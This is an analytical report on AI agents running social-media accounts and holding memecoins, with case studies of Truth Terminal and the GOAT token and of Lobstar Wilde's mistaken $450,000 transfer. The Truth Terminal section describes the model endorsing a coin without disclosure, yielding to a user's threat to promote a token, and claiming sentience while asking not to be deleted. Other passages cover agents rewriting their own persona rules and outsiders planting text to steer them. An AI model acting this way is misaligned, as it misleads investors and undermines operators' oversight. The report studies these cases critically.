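# AI agents that won fame and crypto tokens on social platforms, and what their conduct shows

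## What these agents are, how they come to hold tokens, and what counts as a norm

Since 2024, AI agents have run their own accounts on social platforms such as X, and some have gathered large followings. Strangers have sent several of them cryptocurrency or created crypto tokens in their names. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop and equips with tools, so that it can publish posts, send emails or move money as well as answer questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses much the same definition. An agent's operator is the person or company that sets it up, pays for it and can stop it.

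The best-known early case is Truth Terminal, whose name became associated with a crypto token called GOAT. Other agents have insulted people, sent spam or given away a fortune by mistake. These episodes may show that agents can do many more things than they can judge well, or they may mostly reflect what operators chose to build and what speculators were willing to buy.

### From language model to account holder

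A language model on its own produces text when someone sends it text, and then stops. To make it run an account, a programmer wraps it in software that repeats a short cycle. The software fetches recent posts and replies and puts them into the model's input along with standing instructions. The model then writes either plain text or a request to use a tool, such as "publish this reply". The software carries out the request, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, until the model makes no more requests. A timer starts the next cycle.

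OpenClaw, open-source software that became popular in early 2026 for running a personal agent, has a timer that its developers call the heartbeat. By default it fires every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of login. Each time, the model reads a checklist and deals with anything on it. If there is nothing to do, it replies with a fixed code that the software discards, so the agent can stay silent. Under the default rules in OpenClaw's documentation, it should do so late at night and whenever nothing is new since the last check.

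A platform can also influence how its agents behave. Moltbook is a Reddit-like site for agents that opened in January 2026, and *Form Without Function* (2026) describes how it does this. The operator installs a file of instructions from Moltbook. The agent then downloads another file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it, checking the feed and possibly commenting or posting. The instructions include the advice to "be the friend who shows up". So when an agent posts on Moltbook around the clock, instructions from the site's owners are a good part of the reason.

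The account's voice comes from a persona, the character the model is trained or instructed to play. OpenClaw keeps the persona in a text file named SOUL.md, which the software loads at each activation (*Autoreflection*, 2026). Earlier sessions survive only as files and saved history, which matters in the case of the agent Lobstar Wilde. The default text in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and includes a request for opinions. Eliza, a framework for crypto developers, uses a "character file" for the same purpose. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which separate modules connect the character to X or Discord and to a blockchain, so one configuration can combine a personality, an account and the means to pay.

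An agent's persona file seems to influence its posts more than the underlying model does. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, at about 400 sessions each. Four of them differed from a default agent only in the persona file, SOUL.md. The agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, the one told to explain things averaged 261, and the default agent averaged 92. When the researchers kept the default files and changed the model instead, averages ranged only from 96 to 216. The design somewhat exaggerates the persona file's effect, because each session of the persona agents began with an order to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the agents in the model comparison got no such order. There was also only one agent per condition, and the measures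 (word counts, question marks, phrases like "I disagree") capture style, not whether a post was a good idea.

### Who checks a post before it appears

Two accounts can sound equally independent even if a person approves every line that one of them posts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. An agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, however capable it is, and even a weak agent can run all day unattended. They distinguish five roles for the user: operator (used more narrowly than above, for someone who steers throughout), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

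For accounts that post in public, a coarser scale will do. It has three settings:

- Approval: a human reads each post and releases it.
- Supervision: the agent posts by itself while a human watches and can step in.
- No review: nobody looks at actions before they happen, and the operator learns of them afterwards, if at all.

People seem to move down this list as they get used to an agent. Anthropic studied users of Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that newcomers let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so they had replaced approval with supervision. Across Anthropic's wider business traffic, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved somehow, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.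 These figures are reassuring, but they describe a different population from the agents in this report, since nearly half of that traffic was software engineering. Claude itself also did the classifying.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether an agent posts on its own or because a human prompted it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to infer this from the timing of posts. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, the study divides the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent on a scheduled heartbeat should post at even intervals and score low, while one that a human prompts at irregular times should score high. The study treats scores under 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores over 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. About 15% of the accounts scored under 0.5.

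A heartbeat is only an opportunity to post, so an agent can post irregularly without human involvement. If such an agent posts on a random one in ten of its heartbeats, its score is the square root of 1 − 0.1, or about 0.95, nearly in the human range. Switching the heartbeat off for eight hours every night, which OpenClaw allows, raises the score to about 1.04, just above the threshold for human prompting. The study acknowledges that the method can also miss human involvement, since an operator can dictate an advertisement and have the agent publish it at regular intervals. Timing is often the only clue available without the operator's files and logs.

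### Wallets, memecoins and market capitalisation

An agent that posts autonomously does not necessarily control any money. A crypto token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Each holding sits at an address, and a wallet is the set of secret keys that lets its holder move tokens from that address. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, list how this arrangement differs from a bank account. There is generally no institution that can freeze the funds or halt a payment, addresses carry no names, and nobody can reverse a completed payment, so an agent that sends money to the wrong person gets it back only if that person returns it.

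*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that whoever has the keys controls the funds. Keys are data and can be copied, so the agent's software and the operator can each hold a copy. Alternatively, the operator can keep the only copy and make payments when the agent asks for them in a post. The paper sketches several arrangements for future agents that copy themselves: each copy has its own wallet, all share one from which the developer can withdraw, or each has a private wallet and pays a kind of tax into a shared one. Who can withdraw the funds also matters for any agent said to be rich today, because if the operator can empty the wallet, the agent owns the money only in a figurative sense.

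Blockchain records don't settle whether an agent makes its own trades. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) examined ten prominent AI investment projects and found only three that actively traded pooled funds. Four of the ten had public addresses, but even for those the researchers could not tell whether software had initiated the trades or a person had signed them by hand. The finding is more persuasive because two of the three researchers work for Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm whose business would gain from the opposite answer.

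Most of the tokens in these stories are memecoins, which are crypto tokens with no business or asset behind them and whose price depends on attention. Creating one takes almost no effort. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025) reports that since November 2024, a bot called Clanker on the social network Farcaster has issued a memecoin for anyone who mentions it in a post with a name and a description. The creator doesn't need permission from the person or AI agent the coin is named after.

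Headlines report a token's market capitalisation, which is the last traded price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. If a memecoin has a billion units and the latest buyer paid one cent each for a thousand of them, that $10 purchase implies a market capitalisation of $10 million. An agent with 5% of the supply then holds $500,000 on paper, but it would probably get much less if it tried to sell. In one real case, the token of Axelrod, a trading agent, peaked at a market capitalisation of about $22.7 million, while the money Axelrod had to trade with never exceeded $2,244 in the daily records of Yu and colleagues. Traders can also manipulate the last price. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) found concrete signs of manipulation, such as people trading with themselves to fake demand, in 82.6% of high-performing memecoins.

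An agent can come to hold crypto tokens in three ways. First, anyone who knows its address can send it tokens, which it cannot refuse. Promoters use such gifts to suggest an endorsement, and in early 2025 they sent more than 700 copycat and spam coins to Donald Trump's wallet. Second, the service that launches a token can pay the agent part of the fee on each trade, through an address chosen at launch. Third, the agent can buy tokens itself, but this requires a trading tool that many agents lack and that is optional in Eliza. Only purchases involve a decision by the agent to acquire tokens, and only if the agent actually initiated them. An agent may hold none of the coin named after it.

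"Token" also has a second meaning. A model token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes, and model companies bill by the number of them. By OpenClaw's estimate, a heartbeat that includes the full conversation history uses about 100,000 model tokens, and a stripped-down one uses 2,000 to 5,000. At 48 heartbeats a day, the full version uses 4.8 million. The operator normally pays for these. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding once its expected revenue at least equals its operating cost, E[R] ≥ C, where C is the total cost of the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent could in principle use crypto tokens to pay for model tokens, which is one reason people find agents with wallets interesting.

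### Norms, and the difference between ability and judgement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as social rules that mark out what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community. Some also appear in law, but norms can work without being written down. A sanction is any response that leaves someone worse off for breaking a norm. O'Donnell's *Social Norms & Law* (2007) describes such communal responses as potentially "swift and cutting".

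Online norms include disclosing that you own an investment you recommend, not pasting the same message under fifty unrelated posts, and not ridiculing a private individual before a large audience. People who break such norms may get a sarcastic reply, be muted or blocked, or be banned. *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that norms differ between groups and change over time, that groups rarely spell them out in full, and that sanctions often don't show which rule someone broke. A newcomer whose post gets forty downvotes may not know whether it was rude, off topic, too long or a joke made too late.

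Capability means how well an agent can carry out a task it is given. Wisdom here means judging well what is worth doing, when to hold back, and when one does not know enough to act. An agent may be able to write and send two hundred tailored emails in an hour, but getting better at this does not by itself make it a better judge of whether two hundred strangers should receive them. The two can overlap in practice. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This looks like some awareness of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautioned that it may not stop at the right moments.

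Bad conduct, such as an agent mocking a stranger in a reply, has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have broken a norm it knew, meaning only that the rule was in its instructions or that the model states it correctly when asked. It may not have known the norm, because the community never wrote it down. *NormGym* (2026), an experiment on agents joining unfamiliar groups, suggests this is common. Strong models in the experiment largely followed norms once someone stated them but struggled to infer them from how others behaved. Or someone may have told the agent to ignore the norm, in which case the agent was following an instruction and the complaint belongs with whoever gave it.

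Without an agent's persona file as it stood at the time, an observer usually cannot tell whether the agent disobeyed a rule, did not know of it, or was following instructions. OpenClaw's default persona includes the rule "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for." If an agent with that rule in its file launches an unrequested public attack, it has broken the rule. But OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* also offers operators a prompt that tells the agent to rewrite the file, permits swearing, and orders it to delete any rule that could appear in an employee handbook. That would include the rule about checking first. The guide does warn that the tone must still suit a public setting. *Autoreflection* notes that outsiders can also steer an agent into editing its own persona file by planting text, if the agent has permission to change the file.

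The evidence consists of case reports, counts of activity across whole platforms, market and court records, controlled experiments, and theory. Case reports are the most detailed but suffer most from selection, because only agents that became famous get written up. By September 2025, people had launched over 17,000 agents on a single platform, Virtuals, according to Yu and colleagues. If reporters covered twenty of them, that would be about one in 850. Failures also disappear from price lists. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) collected 1,837 listings of AI-related crypto tokens, of which 545 were not trading at the cutoff date. Outrage and large sums of money are also much of what makes an agent famous, so famous agents would look reckless and rich even if the typical agent were neither. A case report can establish that something happened and sometimes how. Measuring how often it happens requires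 platform-wide counts, such as Ayan's *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 Moltbook agents, most of them obscure.

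## Case report: Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Truth Terminal is an account on X that publishes text from a language model. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, built it in 2024. Within five months a prominent investor had given it $50,000 in bitcoin, strangers had filled its wallet with memecoins, and the press was calling it the first AI millionaire. Ayrey has described his part in these events in several interviews, so readers can work out roughly which decisions were his.

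### The Infinite Backrooms and the training text

The project grew out of Ayrey's conversations with Claude Opus, a model that Anthropic released in early 2024. Pirate Wires, an online publication that interviewed him in March 2025, reports that he wanted his evenings back, so he connected two copies of the model, which could then talk to each other indefinitely without a human. He had primed one copy with themes like consciousness and self-awareness. The other had a prompt that made it imitate a computer, which took it out of its usual role as an assistant.

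Ayrey published the transcripts on the website Infinite Backrooms. *Truth Terminal*, a timeline posted on the forum LessWrong, dates the launch to 19 March 2024. The opening prompt described the models' setting as a safe place, gave them Ctrl+C as a "safeword" and included a promise that Ayrey would step in if things became dangerous, though according to the timeline he never did.

About 9,000 conversations followed, and Ayrey estimates that about a third of them drifted towards Hinduism, Taoism or Buddhism. One produced the "Goatse Gospel", a mock scripture about Goatse, an extreme sexual image that pranksters have tricked people into opening since 1999. Pirate Wires credits the two models with inventing this religion, but Walker writes in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, a BBC profile from October 2025, that Ayrey's goading helped. Even without goading, one obscene religion in 9,000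 conversations would be poor evidence of what the models usually write. The religion became important because Ayrey picked it out and wrote a paper about it with help from another copy of Claude.

He then fine-tuned Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, by training it further on a smaller body of text so that it would pick up that text's style and recurring themes. Ayrey told TechCrunch, in an interview retold in All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, that the text included the Goatse paper and many of his own chats with Claude, in which he had planned businesses, written about past traumas and worked out how to help friends through psychedelic experiences.

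In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project published by Agnew, Ayrey put the total at "maybe 500 megabytes". At six characters a word, that is more than 80 million words. One man could not have typed that much in a few months, so if the figure is right, most of it must be Claude's side of the conversations or repeated passages.

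Repetition in the training data helped shape Truth Terminal's character. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he had meant to make a copy of himself, but a mistake in his code oversampled the moments when something he wrote made Claude refuse. The new model therefore learned mostly from Ayrey at his most provocative, and it sounded like him as a teenager, when he trolled other players in World of Warcraft. Because this character was in the model itself, Ayrey could change it mainly by retraining the model or being selective about what he published, whereas an operator can rewrite a persona file like OpenClaw's SOUL.md in a minute.

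The account's first post, on 17 June 2024, was "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths", according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*, though Pirate Wires puts the start in July. A program that Ayrey calls World Interface shows the model its feed and lets it type commands, including one that drafts a post. The prompt in the LessWrong timeline instructs the model always to return to Twitter and describes the posting command as its best friend. The model's enthusiasm for posting therefore came partly from its instructions, much as it does for the agents on Moltbook.

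The account didn't mention Goatse for three weeks. It first did so on 8 July, about three hours after a user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts". The timeline treats this as an example of a sleeper agent, a model that hides a behaviour until some trigger sets it off. That seems a stretch. The training text was full of Goatse, a user raised a closely related subject, and Ayrey was choosing what to publish, which is enough to explain the delay without any hidden behaviour. The timeline's clock times are more useful than its technical claims, which are unreliable. For example, it describes Ayrey as fine-tuning Claude as well, but by his own account he only prompted it.

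### The grant and the token

In early July Ayrey posted an image of the model's answer when he asked what it would do with $5 million. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, already followed the account. On 8 July he posted "FREE Truth Terminal", and he and Truth Terminal were soon negotiating in public. Truth Terminal asked for money for hardware, technical support and a "stipend" for Ayrey, and wrote that it hoped for "a chance to escape into the wild".

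Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, which he later described as a grant with no strings attached. Ayrey says Andreessen first contacted him privately to check that the bot was autonomous, and was satisfied that it was. Andreessen did not respond when the BBC asked him about it.

A token was under discussion from the start. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* lists a token launch among the projects the grant was meant to support. Yet Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* quotes Truth Terminal, in the same days, demanding protection from "destruction / cancellation / tokenisation / commodification". Such contradictions are normal for a model that writes each post afresh from its training and whatever it has just read, and they make it hard to treat any single post as evidence of a settled preference.

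Truth Terminal never launched a coin of its own. A stranger did it instead, and the timeline gives the sequence to the minute, starting on the evening of 10 October 2024:

- At 10:11 pm Truth Terminal posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus.
- At 11:17 pm a crypto enthusiast replied with a link to a new memecoin of that name, with the ticker GOAT.
- At 1:16 am Ayrey asked Truth Terminal whether it endorsed the coin and would buy any.
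- At 1:28 am Truth Terminal posted that it did endorse it.

The coin came from pump.fun, a website where anonymous users can create memecoins. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes Truth Terminal's promise to keep writing about the species "until I manifest it into existence", and treats the coin as an example of hyperstition, a fiction that becomes real because people act on it. That description is fair as long as readers remember that people made the fiction real, one by creating the coin within 66 minutes of reading a joke and others by buying it.

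People bought a lot of GOAT after Truth Terminal endorsed it. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put the token's market capitalisation at just under $300 million the following week. The market capitalisation passed $500 million a few days later. Walker reports that it exceeded $1 billion within a month, then fell by more than 90% to about $80 million by October 2025.

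Truth Terminal's wallet gained value as the market rose. People sent it GOAT and many other coins, hoping it would mention them. It also held Fartcoin, a memecoin that came out of one of its brainstorming sessions and reached a market capitalisation of $2.4 billion in January 2025. All Global News put the wallet at about $37.5 million in December 2024. Walker gives two peaks for 2025, $50 million and $66 million. All of these are paper values. Apart from Andreessen's bitcoin, the fortune consisted largely of donated coins that then rose in price, so it is not evidence that the model could trade.

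### What Ayrey decided

Much of the early coverage described Truth Terminal as acting alone. The Donut's *How a bot created a new "meme religion"* (2024) called it "the first known autonomous AI millionaire in history". The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* said it could post "without human intervention", and The Information wrote that it had promoted GOAT without any prompting from Ayrey. Horowitz and Andreessen's podcast announcement, *Truth Terminal* (2024), called it an "autonomous chatbot" that produced its content "independently", though Andreessen was not a neutral witness because he had paid for the experiment. Daily Dot was more sceptical, adding "Or… not" after repeating the claim that the bot was about to become a crypto millionaire "all on its own".

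Ayrey's own statements don't support the phrase "without human intervention". Know Your Meme reported in July 2024 that he acknowledged curating the account by prompting the model and posting what it wrote. He told Agnew that he selects "branches". A language model draws its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to many continuations. Ayrey looks at several, picks one, and generates further continuations from there. Walker confirms that Truth Terminal can't post without Ayrey's input. Ayrey told the BBC that removing himself from the process would be easy but "irresponsible".

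So Truth Terminal is at the approval end of the autonomy scale, and is less independent in this respect than an ordinary OpenClaw agent on Moltbook.

Ayrey replies that the words are still the model's. He says he tries to choose the continuation that best represents its intent, and he describes his rule as "I can't cheat. I have to let it tweet." He may well be sincere, but choosing among drafts is a powerful form of editing. Suppose one in ten of a model's drafts is outrageous and its operator reads ten drafts before each post. The chance that at least one is outrageous is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. An operator who liked outrageous posts could then fill nearly two thirds of the feed with them, and the model would still have written every word. These numbers are invented, but Ayrey did tell Agnew that he steers towards "branches of novelty". Without the rejected drafts, nobody can tell how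 typical the published posts are.

He was more careful with the GOAT endorsement. He told the BBC that he asked several times whether Truth Terminal endorsed or condemned the coin, and checked whether the answers were consistent. Truth Terminal endorsed it "basically in all of the branches", so he approved the post. This is good evidence that he didn't pick out an unusually favorable answer. It also contradicts The Information, since the endorsement came twelve minutes after a direct question from the operator.

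Consistency can't show that the model had thought the matter over. Ayrey was asking a model steeped in Goatse about a coin named after the Goatse joke it had posted three hours earlier, so few of the branches were likely to say no. Neither Walker nor the timeline mentions Ayrey asking the model who had created the coin, who already held it, or who might lose money. A person with good judgement would want those questions answered before recommending an investment to tens of thousands of followers.

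Ayrey meant the approval step to stop posts that were "truly horrible", in Walker's phrase, and his example was a post that incites a riot. He judged other posts by whether they were faithful to the character, and a reckless endorsement was in character. Human review therefore did little to prevent this kind of mistake, even though it worked as Ayrey intended.

A better argument for the agent's independence is that it influenced the man who was supposed to control it. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". He told the BBC that it was like a badly behaved dog and that the dog was in a sense walking him, especially once people started giving it money. This influence was real and made his approval a weaker safeguard, but he could still refuse, and by his own account he sometimes did. When Agnew raised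 the subject of agents, Ayrey wondered aloud whether the agent was the model, the ideas it spread or the bot as a whole.

The model had less control over the money than over its posts. According to All Global News, any withdrawal from the wallet that received Andreessen's grant needed the consent of both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council. The LessWrong timeline says only that the grant went to Ayrey's wallet. In both accounts, only humans could move the funds, though the model could request it.

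### Four broken norms and their sources

The most obvious breach is the obscenity, most of which comes from the training text. That text included the Goatse paper, and the coding error gave extra weight to the exchanges in which Ayrey had pushed Claude too far. Nobody planned that result, but Ayrey saw it before he opened the account and released the model because he found it funny. The audience then rewarded it, and Pirate Wires reports that the account gained 8,000 followers in its first week. Ayrey's filtering may have made the posts less obscene, since he says there are things he doesn't let Truth Terminal post. This looks more like an operator choosing to publish a character that ignores a norm than an agent failing to understand it.

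People who recommend an investment should disclose that they own it, and Truth Terminal praised GOAT while its wallet was receiving GOAT. It is unclear whether the wallet held any when Truth Terminal first endorsed the coin, about two hours after the coin appeared in its replies. The wallet was public, so a buyer could have looked up the holdings, but that is a lot to expect of someone reading a joke on X. Ayrey, who approved the posts, also praised the coin and received large amounts of it, so he had a financial interest in what he approved.

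The audience did the most to prompt this behaviour. A stranger created GOAT and showed the model the link. Others followed with thousands of coins, and Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* describes a stream of entrepreneurs and influencers trying to nudge the bot towards their projects. One user got the model to post about a token by threatening to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. A human promoter would presumably have dismissed the threat, so the post is perhaps the clearest sign of the model's own poor judgement. Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the model's contact with crypto accounts.

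The training text contributed too. Blockworks reports that fans searched the logs of the original Claude conversations and found an outline for another memecoin, called SCOOP. If that log was in the training set, the model had been trained on text about launching memecoins before anyone on X suggested launching one.

Truth Terminal also claims to be sentient. The audience can't be the original source of these claims, because the model was already telling Ayrey that it didn't want him to delete it when he first switched it on. He had trained it on long conversations about consciousness, and it produced similar text. Ayrey doesn't take the claims at face value and points out that it has also claimed to be a forest, a god and Ayrey himself. One early post described a nightmare about being a machine learning model and ended with gratitude for being human. Such claims can mislead followers, and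 Ayrey approved them for publication. They give no information about whether Truth Terminal feels anything, because after this training it would make them either way.

The model asked for money mostly in response to prompts. Ayrey asked it what it would do with $5 million and published the answer, and Andreessen then asked about its plans. The model supplied the details, including the stipend for its operator. A billionaire knowingly paying $50,000 for an amusing experiment seems to have done little harm. Kevin Munger, a political scientist whom Walker interviewed, is more worried about imitators. He does not accuse Ayrey of anything illegal, but expects people to use such tools "to convince people to send their owners money".

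### The hack of Ayrey's account

On 29 October 2024 someone took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to advertise new memecoins, an episode sometimes confused with the agent's own conduct. Ayrey, who was on holiday in Thailand, learned of it from two colleagues. He says the attacker had used forged documents to impersonate him to the company that managed his web domain. It took him three days to get the account back.

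In *ZachXBT's latest investigation* (2024), ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who follows payments on public blockchains, traced $2.178 million to six scam coins that the attackers promoted from the account over several days. The coins were pump-and-dump schemes, in which insiders buy a coin cheaply, advertise it to a large audience and sell when the price jumps.

The payment records are hard to reconcile with some people's suspicion that Ayrey staged the hack to rob his own followers. ZachXBT found that one of the addresses that had bought in early sent money the next day to a deposit address at an online casino. The same casino address had received money connected with the hijacked accounts of McDonald's, the singer Usher and a Japanese aquarium. ZachXBT accused a former professional Fortnite player known as Serpent of helping to run the whole series of hacks, which took in about $3.5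 million. This is a private investigator's accusation, which no court is bound to accept.

Truth Terminal was not involved in the attack. Its X account and wallet were untouched, and the attackers were humans posting under Ayrey's name. The case is still relevant to anyone who runs a famous agent, because the operator becomes a target. Ayrey later moved Truth Terminal's assets to a more secure wallet.

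### The foundation and the claim to rights

In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation for Truth Terminal. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, the foundation is meant to protect the agent from outside interference and help it pursue its goals, with legal and technical support. Human custodians make contracts on its behalf. ChainCatcher calls the structure a short-term solution until Truth Terminal can become an autonomous entity.

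Ayrey and Truth Terminal's finance committee made the first big financial decision. In early January they discussed how to manage the wallet without disturbing the market. They accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for part of the Fartcoin holdings, on condition that the buyer wouldn't resell in a way that affected the price, and completed the sale privately on 21 January. Some of the proceeds went into buying more GOAT.

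The sale was fairly prudent. Fartcoin had reached its $2.4 billion valuation that same month, and a large sale on the open market could have pushed the price down. Buying more GOAT is harder to defend as prudent, and it increased the agent's stake in a coin it had promoted. In ChainCatcher's account, the people involved were Ayrey and the committee, so neither decision is evidence about the model.

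By October 2025 the account had nearly 250,000 followers and the plans for it had become more ambitious. Walker describes the Truth Collective, which is to be a non-profit that owns the wallets, the intellectual property and the related digital assets until the law allows AIs to own property. Ayrey's stated aim is for Truth Terminal to "own itself", and the account has argued for the same thing. It posted that it is "probably a person" and should have the right to its own voice, to decide how others use it, and "to tokenise myself", although in July 2024 it had demanded protection from being tokenised.

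Walker also interviewed Fabian Stelzer, founder of the AI agent platform Glif, who rejects the basis of the claim. He argues that a model like this one runs only while responding to input and is "kind of dead" between prompts, with no desires that a right could protect. That argument proves less than he suggests, because a system could in principle have interests while it is running, even if it has none between prompts. A more practical objection is that Ayrey trained the model, chooses its posts and set up the body that would speak for it. Since any request for independence needs his approval, it can't show that the agent wants to be independent of him.

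It might still make sense to give such an agent a legal structure. Someone has to be answerable for a wallet worth millions, and a non-profit with named custodians is better than an anonymous key holder. But this is an argument for holding the humans accountable, and it applies equally if Truth Terminal has no interests.

Walker's profile is the most recent detailed source on the project, so the state of the account and the wallet in 2026 is uncertain. At the time of the profile, Truth Terminal was still posting, often dozens of times a day, and its listed goals included planting "a LOT of trees", investing in property and buying Marc Andreessen. Ayrey was putting much of his effort into Upward Spiral, a venture-backed research company that hopes to improve future models by adding more benevolent text to their training data.

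### A teenager's voice and a toddler's reasoning

Ayrey told Agnew that Truth Terminal "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler". He added that many people were making a lot of money from the output of what was basically a baby. His view is close to the idea that agents have more capability than wisdom, and he has read more of the model's output than anyone else.

The remark has some support. The model could hold the attention of a quarter of a million people and amuse a billionaire enough that he paid its bills, but it also gave in to a threat involving a bathtub. Still, the remark is an impression from an interview, not a test result, and the coding error is known to have caused the teenage voice. The error may also explain some of the toddler-like behavior, since a model trained to play a reckless character will write reckless things even if it could reason better in another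 role. A fair test would check whether the original Llama model, without the extra training, would also endorse a stranger's hour-old coin and give in to the same threat. If it declined, the persona would be the better explanation, and if it went along, the toddler remark would look more like a description of the underlying model. Even then, the result would apply to an open model from 2024, which is far weaker than the agents people run today.

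The LessWrong timeline goes further and concludes that the case demonstrates an AI successfully manipulating markets. Its best additional evidence is that a coin called Russell rose 30% within hours of a brief endorsement on 21 October. That is suggestive, but memecoins often move that much for no clear reason, so one price rise without a comparison proves little. It also seems odd to call it manipulation by the AI when Ayrey approved the posts and the buyers knew they were gambling on a joke. The case does show that a model's text can move a lot of money once enough people are watching for it, even if the model has no plan.

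Ayrey called the affair a study in "the tail risks of unsupervised infinite idea generation". The description fits the Backrooms, where two models wrote to each other for as long as the script ran, but it fits the X account much less well because he supervised it. The people who lost money were mostly late buyers of GOAT, who had no say in what he approved.

There is one hint of what Truth Terminal would have done with real control of its wallet. Pirate Wires reports that by March 2025 it had repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all of its memecoin money, which the article presents as a sign that it was becoming sweeter and more generous. But the offers cost the model nothing because, unlike an agent with its own keys, it couldn't transfer the money itself.

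## Case report: Lobstar Wilde and the $450,000 gift

Lobstar Wilde, an agent that joined X in February 2026, could move its own money without asking anyone, which Truth Terminal could not do. On its third day it tried to send a stranger about $300 in crypto tokens and instead sent all 52 million it held, worth about $450,000 on paper. Its operator was Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who had previously led AI at Cline, a startup that makes a coding agent. He described what went wrong in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, and nearly everything known about what happened inside the agent comes from him.

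### Two versions of the agent's instructions

Pash built the agent with OpenClaw, which was then about three months old. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying autonomous agents, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. He renamed it twice in late January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns.

By his own account, Pash was cautious at first. He had helped a friend set up OpenClaw, and LinkedIn banned the friend the next day. For weeks he let his own agent read and write but gave it no money and no contact with anyone else. Then he got bored and gave it an X account, a wallet with $50,000 in SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), access to trading services, and tools for searching the web and downloading books. He apparently didn't review its posts or payments before they went out.

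Accounts differ on what Pash told the agent to do. In his retrospective, he says he told it to be itself and have fun. The press mostly reported a financial target. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* calls Lobstar Wilde a trading agent designed to turn $50,000 into $1 million, and two other crypto news sites, HodlFM (2026) and ForkLog (2026), give the same figure. The launch post that HodlFM quotes announces the wallet and adds "Told him make no mistakes", a stock joke among people who prompt coding agents, but it doesn't mention a target. SolanaFloor reports that Pash also promised the agent an X account to document its progress towards becoming a millionaire.

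Both versions could be accurate, because an operator can advertise one goal on X and write another in the persona file. The million-dollar target was also familiar by then. ForkLog reports that Kevin Xu, head of a company called Alpha AI, had earlier told the same software to earn $1 million with his portfolio. It produced 25 strategies and more than 3,000 reports, and lost all the money.

Lobstar Wilde's behaviour fits an instruction to "have fun" much better than an order to reach $1 million. It collected thirty-five books, posted alchemical images without captions and wrote parables about beggars and candles. The difference matters for judging what came next, because each gift of money would have needed justification under an order to reach $1 million. If the agent was told to have fun, it stayed within its instructions until it sent the wrong amount.

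### A coin from strangers and a habit of mocking gifts

Within hours the account had thousands of followers, and strangers had created a memecoin called LOBSTAR. They gave the agent about 5% of the supply and set its wallet to receive a fee on every trade. Neither the agent nor Pash had decided to acquire the tokens or the fees.

People began asking Lobstar Wilde for money in its replies. It routinely picked one of them, bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent that person the tokens, and reposted the request to its followers with a cutting remark. Pash found this "particularly amusing" and called it "charity and humiliation in equal measure".

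He traces the habit to *The Accursed Share*, by the French writer Georges Bataille, which he summarizes as saying that excess wealth must be squandered for no reason. He may be right, since the agent was rewriting its SOUL.md file to absorb whatever it read. But it also had a flippant persona and an audience that kept asking for money, and nobody ran a copy without the book to compare their behavior.

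The agent bought new tokens for each gift even though it already had about 52 million. This left the original holding untouched and earned the wallet a small fee on each purchase. But the agent then had to keep the tokens meant for the gift separate from the far larger holding in the same wallet.

### The crash and the transfer

On 22 February Pash woke to find that the agent's heartbeat had stopped more than six hours earlier. He messaged it on Telegram and got only an error. A tool name in the conversation exceeded the 200-character limit.

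One overlong tool name could disable the whole agent. OpenClaw keeps the model's tool requests, including the tool names, in the conversation history and sends that history to the company hosting the model with every call. Once the history included an overlong name, the company's server rejected every call before it reached the model. Pash doesn't know how the name got so long, but he believes a newer version of OpenClaw had already fixed the bug.

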